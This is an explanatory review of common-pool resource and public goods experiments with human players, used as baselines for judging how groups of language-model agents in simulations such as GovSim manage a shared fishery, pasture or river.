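# Human commons experiments as baselines for language-model agents

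## The games, the yardsticks and the players

A common-pool resource is hard to fence off, and each unit one person takes is lost to the others. Fisheries, forests, groundwater basins and irrigation systems are the usual examples. The people who share one have an incentive to take too much. A fisher who takes an extra ton, for example, keeps all of it, while the damage to the stock falls on everybody. The biologist Garrett Hardin concluded in 1968 that users left to themselves would overuse such a resource. Since the late 1980s, researchers have tested that conclusion in experiments, both in the laboratory and with working farmers and fishers, as Janssen recounts in *A behavioral perspective on the governance of common resources*.

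Since 2024, researchers have also run games of this kind with language-model agents. Each agent is a program that describes a situation in text to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and then carries out the choice it finds in the model's reply. Readers need to know the rules of the games to judge from the numerical results whether groups of agents look after a shared resource better than groups of people do.

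### Two kinds of shared good

In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, the political economist Elinor Ostrom (2009) sorted goods by two properties. One is subtractability, or how much one person's use leaves less for others. The other is how hard it is to keep people out. Fish in a lake score high on both. Food is just as subtractable, but its owner can lock it in a cupboard. It is also hard to keep people from using a public good, such as a weather forecast or national defence, but one person's use does not reduce what is left for others.

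Listening to a weather forecast doesn't use it up, but there is a danger that nobody will pay for it. In *The Drama of the Commons*, Dietz and Ostrom (2002) trace this problem to earlier work on public goods and credit the economist Mancur Olson with bringing it to wide attention in 1965 as the "free-rider problem". Free-riding means contributing little or nothing while sharing in what others provide. In a fishery, the fish are already there, and the danger is that people will take too many. Experimenters have a game for each problem, though some use the names loosely. *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* treats "public goods" and "common pool resource" as two labels for the same contribution game.

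### The public goods game

Four players each receive 20 tokens. Each decides privately how many to keep and how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally among the four, whoever paid. Since 1.6 divided by 4 is 0.4, CORE Econ's *Public goods game*, a teaching version, gives the income from one round as:

income = (20 − own contribution) + 0.4 × (sum of all contributions)

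The marginal return of 0.4 is the amount each player receives for every token put into the pot. This creates the dilemma, because a player who gives a token gets back only 0.4, while the group as a whole gets 1.6.

| Who gives all 20 tokens | In the pot | Each giver earns | Each non-giver earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 80 | 32 | – | 128 |
| Three | 60 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| Two | 40 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
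| One | 20 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| Nobody | 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

If any one giver in the table stops giving while the others don't change, that player's income rises by 12 tokens, from 32 to 44, from 24 to 36, and so on. The bottom row, where all four keep everything and earn 20, is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. The top row is the social optimum, the choices that give the group its largest total payoff. The stakes in the laboratory can be small. In the experiment described in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, which had these same payoffs, a token was worth five euro cents, so free-riding on three full contributors earned an extra 60 cents.

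The dilemma exists only when the marginal return is between 1/n and 1, where n is the number of players. Below 1/n (0.25 with four players), contributing reduces the group's total payoff, so nobody should give. Above 1, players get back more than they give. Inside that range, the Nash equilibrium does not depend on group size, but the payoff from full cooperation does. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* describes groups of 10 and 100 with the same return of 0.3 and 20 tokens per player. Theory predicts zero contributions in both, but full cooperation would earn each player 60 tokens in the small group and 600 in the large one.

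An experimenter can reverse the same game so that players take tokens instead of giving them. *Empirically testing a relationship between cooperation and the prime numbers* draws on an experiment by Gächter and colleagues in which some groups started with 80 tokens in the pot and each player could withdraw up to 20. The incomes are the same as in the table above. Players take from a shared pot, as in a commons, but one player's withdrawal never reduces what the others can withdraw, and there is no stock that heavy withdrawals in one round could deplete for later rounds.

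### The lake

A renewable stock adds exactly that. The version that most agent studies use comes from Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, who built a simulation called GovSim around it. Five fishers share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches at the same moment, and whatever is left then doubles, up to the limit of 100:

next month's stock = the smaller of 100 and 2 × (stock − total catch)

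If the stock falls below 5 tons the lake is dead. At 10 tons each the fishers take 50, leave 50, and find 100 again next month, for ever. At 12 tons each, things go like this:

| Month | Stock at the start | The five ask for | They get | Left in the lake | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The greedier group ends with 160 tons, or 32 each on average. The restrained group has 120 each after a year.

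The greedier group crossed the sustainability threshold, which is the most a group can take in one round without the stock being smaller at the start of the next. In this lake the threshold is half the current stock, so it falls as the stock falls, which makes overfishing harder to undo than it looks. Suppose the five notice in month two that the stock has dropped to 80 tons and go back to catching 10 tons each, which was sustainable at 100. They leave 30, which doubles to 60. The next month they leave 10, which doubles to 20, and the month after that they empty the lake. To hold the stock at 80, they would have to catch 8 tons each, and to get back to 100 in one month, 6 tons each.

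For selfish fishers, emptying the lake in month one, for about 20 tons each, is a Nash equilibrium, because if the other four ask for everything, the fifth gains nothing by holding back. When everyone knows which month is the last, reasoning backward from that month gives the same result. Fish left over in the last month are worthless, so everyone takes as much as they can. In the month before, a ton left in the lake becomes at most two, of which the fisher who left it can expect a fifth, or 0.4 tons, the same marginal return as in the public goods game. Taking the ton is therefore better, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier month, back to the first.

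The argument requires players to know which month is the last. If one fisher empties the lake while the other four take 10 tons each, that fisher gets 60 tons once, as much as six months of restraint would bring, and nothing afterwards. Someone who expects the fishing to go on for years does better to leave enough fish for the stock to recover. GovSim's instructions mention income over "many months" without naming a last one, so the theoretical prediction is less clear-cut than the prediction of zero contributions in the public goods game.

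In many laboratory commons, no stock carries over between rounds, so over-use lowers returns in the same round. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) gives language models a game of this type, in which four players each extract between 0 and 30 tokens. The reward per token falls linearly as the group extracts more, reaching zero at 92 tokens. In the Nash equilibrium, each player extracts about 18.4 tokens worth 0.46 each, for a payoff of about 8.5. The same reward function implies a social optimum of about 11.5 tokens each, for a payoff of 13.2. Selfish players therefore forgo more than a third of what they could have earned, even though there is no stock to collapse.

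### Measuring how a group does

Survival rate is the share of runs in which the resource lasts to the final round, which is the twelfth month in GovSim. Piatti and colleagues ran each scenario five times per model, so the rate within a scenario is coarse, changing in steps of 20 percentage points. They therefore also report survival time, the number of months the resource lasted.

Efficiency is what the group earned or harvested as a share of the most it could have. For the lake, Piatti and colleagues set the maximum at 50 tons a month for twelve months, or 600 tons. The group that took 12 each scores 27% on that scale, and a group that empties the lake at once scores 17%, because it caught 100 tons. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scales welfare from the worst possible outcome to the best, so instant ruin scores zero in its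 own resource game. In the best possible outcome, everyone holds back until the last round and then takes the whole stock, because preserving it no longer matters. A group that shows restraint in all 20 rounds therefore gets about 95%. Efficiency figures from different papers are comparable only if both ends of their scales are defined in the same way.

Over-use is the share of individual harvests that exceed the sustainable amount. Piatti and colleagues use the same symbol for the group's limit and for a single fisher's share of it. In *Kant-Q*, Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026) explicitly divide the threshold by the number of fishers and count every catch above the result.

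Bharadwaj and colleagues also show that these measures can diverge widely. They put five simple learning programs, not language models, into a copy of the GovSim lake. The programs learned by trial and error how much to catch at each level of the stock, and then fished for a year. Equality in the table is 1 when all five catch the same amount and falls as the catches become more unequal. Efficiency is the catch as a share of 120 tons per program.

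| How the programs learned | Months survived | Tons per fisher | Efficiency | Equality | Over-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From their own catch | 1 | 20 | 17% | 0.90 | 99% |
| From the group's average catch | 12 | 2 | 2% | 0.84 | 0% |
| From the group's average catch, with less random trial | 12 | 113 | 94% | 0.70 | 16% |
| Only from months in which all five chose the same catch, with shared random trials | 12 | 120 | 100% | 1.00 | 0% |

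The second group scores perfectly on survival and over-use, but its members caught only 2 tons each in a year, a tenth of what the first group caught in the month before its lake died. A study that reported only survival would rate the second group the same as the third, which kept the lake alive and took nearly all the fish it could, but shared them unequally. So a claim that some agents are "more sustainable" than others, or than people, needs at least one measure of whether the stock lasted and another of what the group got out of it.

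### How a language model takes a seat

In GovSim, the model receives a page-long prompt before each decision. It plays John, a fisherman who shares a lake with Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke. The prompt gives the lake's capacity, the monthly doubling of the fish, their price ($1,000 a ton) and the goal of making the most income in the long run. It then gives the date and a short list of memories, beginning with the current stock. It ends with the question of how many tons John would catch and an instruction to reason step by step and put the number after "Answer:".

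The program reads that number, collects one from each of the other four agents, and applies the catches. If the five requests add up to more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish at random, one unit at a time, until none remain. In the standard version, a moderator then announces who caught what, the agents discuss it in a group chat, and each writes down a sentence to keep. The model itself has no memory between months, so its only record of the past is what the program includes in the next prompt.

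*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a public goods game without conversation. Each agent saw its own last five rounds, plus the others' contributions and payoffs under identifiers that changed every round. The prompt did not give the agent a goal, whereas GovSim's does. People in a laboratory have money at stake, but a model has no comparable incentive unless the prompt supplies one.

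In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) showed agents the last five rounds as a table and accepted only a choice in a fixed format. He let them add a reason but never used it to interpret the choice. He also changed details of the page that have no bearing on the game. Laying out the agent's character description as a table instead of a sentence raised one model's contributions by 21 percentage points of its endowment.

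Willis and colleagues had each model describe a strategy in words and then translate it into computer code, which played the game without any monthly questions to the model. This method makes groups of hundreds practical and lets a person read the strategy before it runs. It also measures something slightly different, a plan made in advance rather than a reaction to what the neighbours have just done.

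Usually a copy of the same model fills every seat, an arrangement called self-play. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that if models of unequal ability played together, the more capable ones might lead or exploit the rest, and researchers couldn't separate that effect from the one under study. But copies of one model tend to share habits and errors, so the sensible unit to count is the whole run rather than the individual player. Bharadwaj and colleagues also point out that the Nash equilibrium assumes a player can change their own choice while everyone else's stays fixed, but identical programs facing identical situations may well change together. Considering what would happen if everybody made the same choice, which is a moral exercise for a human fisher, is therefore close to forecasting the outcome when the players are copies.

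Some experiments do not use self-play. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) place models with fixed partners and in mixed groups, in a six-player game where members may lose what they kept if their group misses a savings target. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), each model plays with a single scripted partner whose rule it knows. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) includes GovSim runs in which different models share one lake.

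### Baselines

A baseline is a result that other results are compared with. If a group of agents contributes 12 tokens out of 20, that is more than the Nash equilibrium and less than the social optimum, but we need to know what people contribute to tell whether it is unusual.

A baseline calculated from theory takes the least work to produce. In the game used by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, each agent earns 40 tokens a round if everyone free-rides and 52 if everyone cooperates fully, so an average of 46 is halfway between the two. (Both figures include 20 tokens that each agent is given to spend on rewarding or punishing others, and can keep instead.) In GovSim, Piatti and colleagues also used only a theoretical baseline, the best possible harvest, and left human players to future work. But people fall short of the optimum too. Janssen reports that when people cannot talk to one another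 or make rules, their average earnings from a commons are close to the Nash equilibrium. Agents that deplete a lake therefore fall short of the theoretical optimum, but they might still do no worse than five human strangers would.

People playing the same game make a better baseline. Bin Tareaf's agents played for ten rounds in groups of four, with 20 points each and a return of 0.4, a standard laboratory design. He took his reference values from published human experiments, in which people contributed about half their endowment in the first round and 15% in the tenth. Before running anything, he defined a match as a result within 10 percentage points of these values.

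More often, studies compare agents with people who played a similar game. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted their game from a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues and printed the human results beside those of the models. Their agents played in groups of seven for 15 rounds. Some of the human figures come from the final periods of the original experiment, and others are averages over all of it. A gap between the human and model results can therefore come from the players, the changed rules, or the part of the game each figure covers.

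## How people harvest a shared resource in the laboratory

Hardin's example was a pasture open to everyone, where each herder keeps adding sheep until the land is overgrazed. According to Janssen, Hardin proposed only two remedies, private ownership and taxes on use, because he assumed that self-interested herders would not organise themselves. A related view, common in political theory, is that a promise to hold back is worthless if nobody outside the group can enforce it.

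Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested that view in experiments at Indiana University. The covenants were promises players made to one another in discussion, and the sword was a fine they could impose on each other. Some groups could only talk, some could only fine, and some could do both. Ostrom (1999), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, collected the results of the whole series, including groups that set their own fines.

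### The payoffs in the Indiana game

Eight players sat at terminals for 20 to 30 rounds. In every round each had tokens to divide between two markets, 10 tokens in one version of the game and 25 in the other. The instructions did not mention fish or timber. Market 1 paid a fixed 5 cents a token, like a wage. Market 2 was the commons. If the group as a whole invested X tokens there, it produced 23X − 0.25X² cents, which the players shared in proportion to what each had put in. A player with e tokens who put x of them into the commons therefore had

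earnings = 5(e − x) + x(23 − 0.25X)

(Ostrom's 1999 article misprints 0.25 as 25. EconPort's *Investment Game*, a teaching page, has the correct figure, and only that figure leads to the predictions Ostrom reports.)

The second bracket is the return on each token in the commons. This return falls by a quarter of a cent for each token anyone adds, and at a total of 72 tokens it equals the 5-cent wage.

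Beyond the wage that players could have earned anyway, the commons adds 18X − 0.25X² cents to the group's income. This is largest when 18 − 0.5X = 0, so the social optimum is 36 tokens, or 4.5 per player, which adds 324 cents a round. But if the others' investments are fixed, a player investing x tokens can earn more by increasing x until 18 − 0.25X − 0.25x = 0. If all eight players maximize their own income in this way, X = 8x, so each invests 8 tokens and the group invests 64. At this Nash equilibrium, the commons adds only 128 cents a round, about 40% of the maximum.

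The optimum is hard to sustain because each player can earn more by investing more, at the others' expense. If everyone is investing 4.5 tokens and one player goes up to 5.5, that player earns 7.6 cents more and the other seven lose a total of 7.9 cents.

Efficiency in these experiments is the share of the 324 cents that a group got. It leaves out wages, so it exaggerates the differences in take-home pay. In the 10-token game, a player earns 66 cents a round at the equilibrium and 91 at the optimum, a much smaller gap than the one between their efficiencies of 40% and 100%. Efficiency can also be negative, which means the group would have earned more by leaving the commons alone.

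### What players did in silence

The players knew the payoff formula, had tables of the results, and had taken part in such experiments before. After each round they learned the group's total investment but not each player's share. When they could not talk, groups with 10 tokens per player reached 37% efficiency, close to the predicted 40%, while groups with 25 tokens per player reached −3%. The theory predicts a total investment of 64 tokens in both games, so it does not explain the difference.

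It does not describe individual players well either, since they rarely invested 8 tokens. Total investment rose until the return dropped sharply, fell until the return recovered, and then rose again. In the conference version of *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, Ostrom (1998) reports that many players later told the experimenters they had followed a rule of thumb: invest more if the commons paid over 5 cents a token in the last round, and less if it paid under 5. Some players in the 10-token game invested all their tokens whenever the return was above 5 cents.

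This rule works badly for the group. The return stays above 5 cents until total investment reaches 72 tokens, where the commons adds nothing, so players who follow the rule keep investing past the equilibrium. Swings in investment reduce earnings further because over-investment loses more than under-investment gains. A group that alternates between 40 and 88 tokens averages the predicted 64, but its efficiency is −5%. Swings are smaller when the eight players have 10 tokens each, because they can invest at most 80 in total, compared with 200 when they have 25 each.

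A simulation supports this account. In 1997 Peter Deadman programmed artificial agents with rules of thumb like the ones players had described and let them play the same game. The agents' investments rose and fell as the players' had. With 10 tokens, the agents ended up near the Nash equilibrium on average, and with 25, their efficiency was near zero. Because simple rules can produce an average that matches the Nash prediction, such a match in a silent group is weak evidence that anyone in it reasoned like the selfish player in the theory.

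### Discussion and fines in the Indiana game

In the groups that could talk, players first played ten rounds without talking. Before each later round, they left their terminals, sat facing one another and discussed what to do. They then went back to make their choices in private, and they did not have to keep to what they had said.

| Condition | Efficiency, 10 tokens each | Efficiency, 25 tokens each | Agreements broken |
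|---|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 37% | −3% | – |
| Discussion before every round | close to 100% | 62% | 5% with 10 tokens, 13% with 25 |
| Fines alone | – | 39% | – |
| One discussion, then fines | – | 85% | – |
| Fines and a joint plan that the group chose | – | 93% | 4% |
| Same choice offered, no agreement reached | – | 56% | 42% |

In the 10-token game, players had 368 opportunities to break an agreement and did so 19 times. When total investment was too high, they scolded the culprit without knowing who it was. Ostrom quotes one complaint, "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon", and reports that such remarks often got the person to comply again.

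With 25 tokens, players broke their agreements more often and each breach did more harm. Suppose a group has agreed on the optimum and one player breaks the agreement in the most profitable way. In the 10-token game, that player invests all 10 tokens and the group loses about 2% of its gain from the commons. In the 25-token game, the player invests about 20 and the group loses nearly a fifth. Results also varied considerably between groups, with EconPort reporting efficiencies from 40% to 80% for repeated discussion in the 25-token game. According to EconPort, a single discussion also raised returns, but they fell again after a couple of rounds.

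Fines worked less well. Players could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents, and the experimenters told these groups each person's investment as well as the total. A selfish player would never pay, since the payer bears the cost and everyone shares the benefit. Many players paid anyway, and did so more often when the fee was low or the fine was large relative to the fee. Most fines went to heavy investors, but a few went to light investors, apparently from players who had been fined and guessed that the light investors were responsible. Efficiency rose to 39%, only about the level the theory predicts without fines, and the fees and fines used up the gain. When players had one discussion before fining began, efficiency reached 85%, or 69% after subtracting fees and fines.

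The highest figure in the 25-token game comes from players who had taken part in earlier sessions. Experimenters asked them whether they wanted fines, how large the fines should be, and how much each person should invest. Four of the six groups reached an agreement, with fines between 10 cents and a dollar. They averaged 93%, compared with 56% for the other two groups. Six groups is a small sample, and each group's own members determined whether it reached an agreement. People who agree easily on rules might also have kept to a plan without them, so the rules may not explain the whole gap.

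### A resource that regrows during play

The Indiana commons had no stock that players could deplete. In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, Janssen, Holahan, Ostrom and colleagues (2010) replaced it with a resource that players could destroy. They tested 165 people in 33 groups of five.

The five players shared a screen showing a grid of 29 by 29 cells, with tokens on 210 of the 841. Each player moved a figure with the arrow keys and pressed the space bar to pick up the token beneath it, which was worth 2 cents. A harvesting period lasted four minutes, and all players moved at the same time. New tokens appeared only in empty cells next to a cell that still held one, so none grew back once players had collected them all.

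*The effect of constrained communication and limited information* (Janssen, Tyson and Lee, 2014) uses the same grid and gives the rule for regrowth. The chance that an empty cell fills in a given second is 1% multiplied by the share of its eight neighbours that hold tokens. Regrowth is therefore slow when the grid is nearly empty, because there are few tokens to spread from, and when it is nearly full, because there are few empty cells. If the tokens are evenly spread, growth is fastest when half the cells are full, at roughly two tokens a second for the whole grid. The best plan is to let the stock grow to that level, harvest only the growth, and take everything in the final seconds. Janssen, Holahan and colleagues estimate that this would bring a group about 665 tokens. A group that takes everything at the start gets little more than the original 210.

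Each group played six periods. In three of them, players could neither chat nor fine one another. In the other three, they could chat by text before harvesting, fine one another while harvesting, or both. Half the groups played the three periods without chat or fines first, and half played them last, so the experimenters could see what happened when they introduced chat or fines and when they removed them.

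The silent groups behaved much as Hardin predicted. They emptied the grid within about 90 seconds and spent the rest of the four minutes looking at a blank screen. With experience, they emptied it even faster in the second and third periods. Janssen, Holahan and colleagues estimated by regression that a silent group collected about 289 tokens in its first period and about 269 in its third.

Groups harvested more as soon as they could talk. They used the chat to decide when and where to harvest, and often agreed to leave the resource alone for a set time. For a group that had just played three silent periods, the regression estimates a harvest of about 407 tokens in the first period with talk and 442 in the third. That is a large improvement, but still only two thirds of what was possible. The agreements were also fragile. In Arizona State University's press release on the study, *Communication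 trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010), co-author Allen Lee said cooperation broke down only when one or two members ignored the rules their group had made.

Fines without talk did not help. A player could give up one token to make another player lose two, and groups that could start fining after three periods without talk earned significantly less than before. Across all groups, fines without talk made no measurable difference to the number of tokens harvested. In half the periods that allowed fines, nobody used them. Players who could not talk said fear of retaliation was an important reason for not fining others. That fear had some basis, since players retaliated after 13% of fines. Adding fines to talk brought no clear gain over talk alone.

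Janssen, Holahan and colleagues suggest that a fine is hard to interpret when players cannot talk. Someone who loses two tokens cannot tell whether the complaint is about their speed, the total they took, or the part of the grid they were clearing. Consistent with this, fined players slowed down afterwards only if the group could talk, and otherwise carried on like everyone else. This ambiguity may also explain why fines helped the Indiana groups more, since players there made one choice per round and a fine could only mean that they had invested too much.

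### What remained after talk or fines ended

Groups that talked for three periods and then stopped did not earn significantly less afterward. In the regression, they collected about 121 tokens more in their silent periods than groups that had never talked. Three periods of fines lowered later harvests by about 32 tokens.

Groups that began with both communication and fines did worse than expected. Their earnings fell significantly once both were removed, although the regression estimate was still about 72 tokens higher than for groups with no such history. Janssen, Holahan and colleagues found the drop only among groups that had used the fines, and concluded that fining weakens agreements. But failing agreements may instead have led to the fines, since groups in that position had more reason to fine people. Those groups might have broken down without communication even if they had never used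 fines. The comparison cannot settle which came first, because the groups themselves chose whether to use fines.

The evidence that talk has a lasting effect is also limited, because it comes from five groups. Janssen, Tyson and Lee later studied 21 groups that talked first and then played in silence. Some had ordinary chat, some could chat only while harvesting, and some could see only the part of the grid near their own figure. Across all 21 groups, earnings fell significantly when talk ended. But the groups most like those of 2010, which had ordinary chat and a full view of the grid, kept much of the benefit. In their silent periods, they earned 129 tokens more than groups that had not yet talked.

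### Why unenforceable promises work

Discussion of this sort changes the outcome in a commons, although game theory predicts that it shouldn't. Game theorists call it cheap talk and expect it to matter only in some games. Two drivers who want to avoid a collision can believe each other about which side of the road they will take, because neither gains by lying. In a commons, a player gains by persuading the others to hold back and then taking more, so listeners should ignore what they hear. Experimenters have found it harder to show why discussion has an effect than to show that it does. In *Science paper*, a note on his website about the 2010 experiment, Janssen wrote that he and his colleagues were unsure of the precise reason.

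Janssen, Tyson and Lee list five possible explanations for the effect of discussion, and any combination of them could be true. Discussion may help people understand the game and work out a plan. It may make them feel like a group. It may show them who is inclined to cooperate, let them make commitments to one another, or create norms that they can remind each other of.

Harvests after talk ends help to separate these explanations. Players who have grasped that tokens grow back will still know it in the next period, and Janssen, Tyson and Lee expected a feeling of belonging to last as well. Promises and reminders have to be renewed. If understanding and group feeling fully explained the benefit of talk, harvests should have held steady once the chat closed, but in the 21 groups they fell. The benefit also faded within a few rounds in the Indiana experiments, although players had the formula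 and the tables in front of them and presumably remembered what they had worked out in their one discussion. Still, the gain of 129 tokens that remained after the chat closed suggests that talk also has a lasting effect, most likely a better grasp of how the resource grows.

In a second test, some groups could chat only during the harvest, so anyone typing was not collecting tokens. These groups sent about ten messages a period, compared with about 50 in groups that could chat freely before harvesting. Talking helped less under this restriction, but it still helped. Twelve groups played three silent periods and then three with chat during the harvest, and all twelve harvested more in the second three, by 4% to 61%. Limiting how much of the grid players could see had less effect than limiting their talk.

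The group that improved by 61% sent only 14 messages in three periods. Four seconds into the first of these periods, one player typed "WAIT!!!!!!!". Others asked everyone to stop, pointed out that waiting would bring everyone more, and agreed that sharing was a good idea. In the next period, somebody proposed waiting until the last 30 seconds to take all the tokens, which is close to the best possible strategy. Another group sent 55 messages and improved by 9%, so the number of messages did not decide the outcome. Janssen, Tyson and Lee sorted the messages by content and found that the best groups tended to combine commitments with statements about how everyone ought to behave, while weak groups often spent their time explaining the game. They found no pattern that explained all the differences between groups.

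They suggest that a message sent during the harvest is convincing because the sender gives up tokens to write it. Their figures give this little support, since players who sent messages did not earn significantly less than those who sent none.

Conditional cooperation is the explanation that fits most of the evidence. Conditional cooperators give more, or take less, when others do so or are expected to. Janssen reports that most participants in experiments of this kind behave this way. They do not want to exploit the others, but when they cannot communicate, they have no reason to expect restraint, and they see the tokens disappearing. A promise gives them a reason to expect it, and a harvest that matches the promise strengthens that expectation. This would explain why a few vague messages can be enough to encourage restraint, why the effect weakens when people can no longer renew their promises,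 and why one or two players who ignore the agreement can make it collapse.

### The human baseline

To compare the two games, their scales need a common starting point. In the grid game, a group that immediately harvests everything on the screen still gets 210 tokens, almost a third of the maximum. The grid figures in this table therefore count only what a group harvested beyond 210, as a share of the 455 additional tokens it could have harvested. The Indiana figures already exclude what players could have earned without the commons. None of the figures deducts the cost of fines.

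| Experiment | Silence | Fines alone | Repeated talk | Talk and fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana, 10 tokens each | 37% | – | close to 100% | – |
| Indiana, 25 tokens each | −3% | 39% | 62% | 85% (one discussion) |
| Grid, Janssen, Holahan and colleagues | 15% | 14% | 47% | 45% |
| Grid, Janssen, Tyson and Lee (free chat, full view) | 13% | – | 59% | – |

The 2010 row uses regression averages for groups that began without communication. The last row comes from five groups that harvested 271 tokens per period without communication and 480 once they could chat.

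People who could not talk got almost nothing more from the resource than they could have had without restraint, except where they had few tokens to overinvest. With regular talk, they got about half to two thirds of what was possible, and nearly all of it in the easiest version. The grid players were college students who had never depended on a fishery for a living, but they played for money and could ruin the resource in minutes. GovSim's standard version gives its agents a discussion every month, so their results should be compared with those of people who talked repeatedly. Results from people who could not talk are the right comparison only for runs in which researchers disable discussion.

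## How language-model agents harvest a shared resource

In GovSim's fishery, the group chat opens after the program has removed all five agents' catches from the lake. A moderator, the Mayor, begins by reporting what each agent caught. Every agent that speaks also states whether its message ends the conversation and, if not, who should speak next. After the conversation, the run ends if the stock has fallen below 5 tons. Otherwise, the remaining fish double and the next month begins.

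Piatti and colleagues print the conversation from one such month. The five had caught 49 tons, leaving 51, enough to refill the lake to its limit of 100. The agent playing John still warned that they were "cutting it close", and the agent playing Kate proposed a joint limit of 40 tons. That limit was a fifth below what the group could safely catch, but it would have left a margin in case someone took too much.

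The agents make their first catch before any discussion, even in an experiment that allows it. If a group empties the lake in the first month, the fair comparison for that month is therefore with people who could not talk to each other.

### The results of 2024

Piatti and colleagues tested models from OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Meta (Llama), Mistral and Alibaba (Qwen). Eight of the sixteen models in their fishery results, including all the Llama models and Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, emptied the lake in the first month of every run. The study's headline result was the 53% survival rate of the best model, GPT-4o.

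The 53% is an average over the lake and two other settings. In one, five shepherds share a pasture with 100 hectares of grass, and each flock eats one hectare a month. In the other, five factory owners share a river, and each pallet of goods pollutes 1% of the water. The remaining grass or clean water doubles every month, as the fish do. The table shows how many of five runs lasted all twelve months. Every model missing from it scored zero in all three settings.

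| Model | Lake | Pasture | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen-110B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4-turbo sustained the fish stock in every fishing run but depleted the pasture by the second month in every grazing run, although the arithmetic is the same. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the lake is easier because it involves one quantity, fish, whereas the other settings involve two, such as sheep and grass. That does not explain why Claude 3 Opus did better with sheep than with fish. These models had evidently not learned a general rule for renewable resources that they could apply across settings.

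Among the groups that survived, GPT-4-turbo's fishers took 91% of the best possible harvest, while GPT-4o's took 59%. Each GPT-4o fisher caught just under 6 tons a month, though the lake could have given each of them 10.

### Fishing without discussion

Piatti and colleagues switched off the chat for four of the better models to find out what it contributes. The results in the lake were as follows.

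| Model | Months survived, with chat | Months survived, no chat | Over-use, with chat | Over-use, no chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 12 | 0.5% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 0.4% | 32% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.6 | 10.5 | 19% | 39% |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 | 10.2 | 29% | 26% |

Three of the four models exceeded their share more often when they could not talk, but none of them depleted the lake any sooner. An agent can exceed its share without depleting the lake if the others take less than theirs or if the group cuts back later.

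The chat mattered more in the other settings, though its effect was not consistent. Without it, GPT-4o's groups kept the river clean for 2.4 months instead of 9.2, and Claude 3 Opus's groups kept the pasture for 2.3 months instead of 10.2. But Claude 3 Opus's groups kept the river clean longer without it, for 3.8 months instead of 1. Across all three settings, over-use rose by 22% without the chat. Survival fell by about a month and efficiency by 4 points, but neither difference was statistically significant.

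Piatti and colleagues conclude that communication is critical for cooperation. Their figures support this for over-use, but only weakly for survival. Communication had a much larger effect among people. In the grid game, where groups without communication harvested everything on the screen within 90 seconds, communication roughly tripled what groups gained by holding back.

### Beliefs about the other fishers

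To investigate why some models managed the lake when most did not, Piatti and colleagues gave each model four sets of 150 short problems and compared the scores with survival times. R² in the table is the share of the variation in survival time between models that the test score accounts for.

| What the problem asked | R² |
|---|---|
| How much will be left next month if everyone takes a given amount? | 0.69 |
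| How much would you take this month? (correct if sustainable) | 0.92 |
| What is the most each can take without the stock shrinking, if all take the same? | 0.76 |
| The same question, without the words "if all take the same" | 0.82 |

Piatti and colleagues treat the last problem as a test of whether a model can form beliefs about others, because the model has to supply its own assumption about what they will do. Some models did much worse when the question left that assumption out. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the fishery questions dropped from 61% to 1%.

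The correlation is still weak evidence that beliefs about others keep a lake's fish stock from collapsing. The last problem still mostly tests arithmetic. Stronger models also tend to score higher on several of these tests, so the correlations cannot separate one skill from another. The test that best predicts survival nearly repeats the game's opening prompt word for word, so its correlation with survival is unsurprising.

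Llama-3-70B could calculate a sustainable catch but rarely chose one unless the prompt gave the limit. It found the sustainable catch in every fishery problem that stated the assumption and in 76% of those that did not. When asked only how much it would catch, it chose a sustainable amount 4% of the time, and in the game it emptied the lake in the first month of every run. When Piatti and colleagues added a sentence stating the limit to the prompt, the same model kept fish in the lake all year.

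A more direct test is to make agents predict one another. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model released in February 2026. The agents could not talk and played 50 games in each setting under several sets of reasoning instructions. The figures below are for the lake. Yuan and colleagues call the first column survival, but it appears to be the average share of the year that the lake lasted, because groups that caught exactly 100 tons, the whole first month's stock, score one twelfth.

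| Instructions to each agent | Share of the year survived | Group's catch (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Reason, then take the most useful action | 47% | 226 |
| Predict the others' catches and respond to them | 63% | 357 |
| Infer the others' intentions and plan to complement them | 29% | 143 |
| Form and test hypotheses about the others' strategies | 81% | 448 |
| Work out whether the resource has to be divided, and take one's own part | 99% | 550 |

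Two of the three kinds of prediction helped and one hurt. Yuan and colleagues argue that prediction can backfire because an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. In their own method, shown in the last row, each agent works out a division that the others, being copies, are likely to work out too. The instructions do not ask for predictions.

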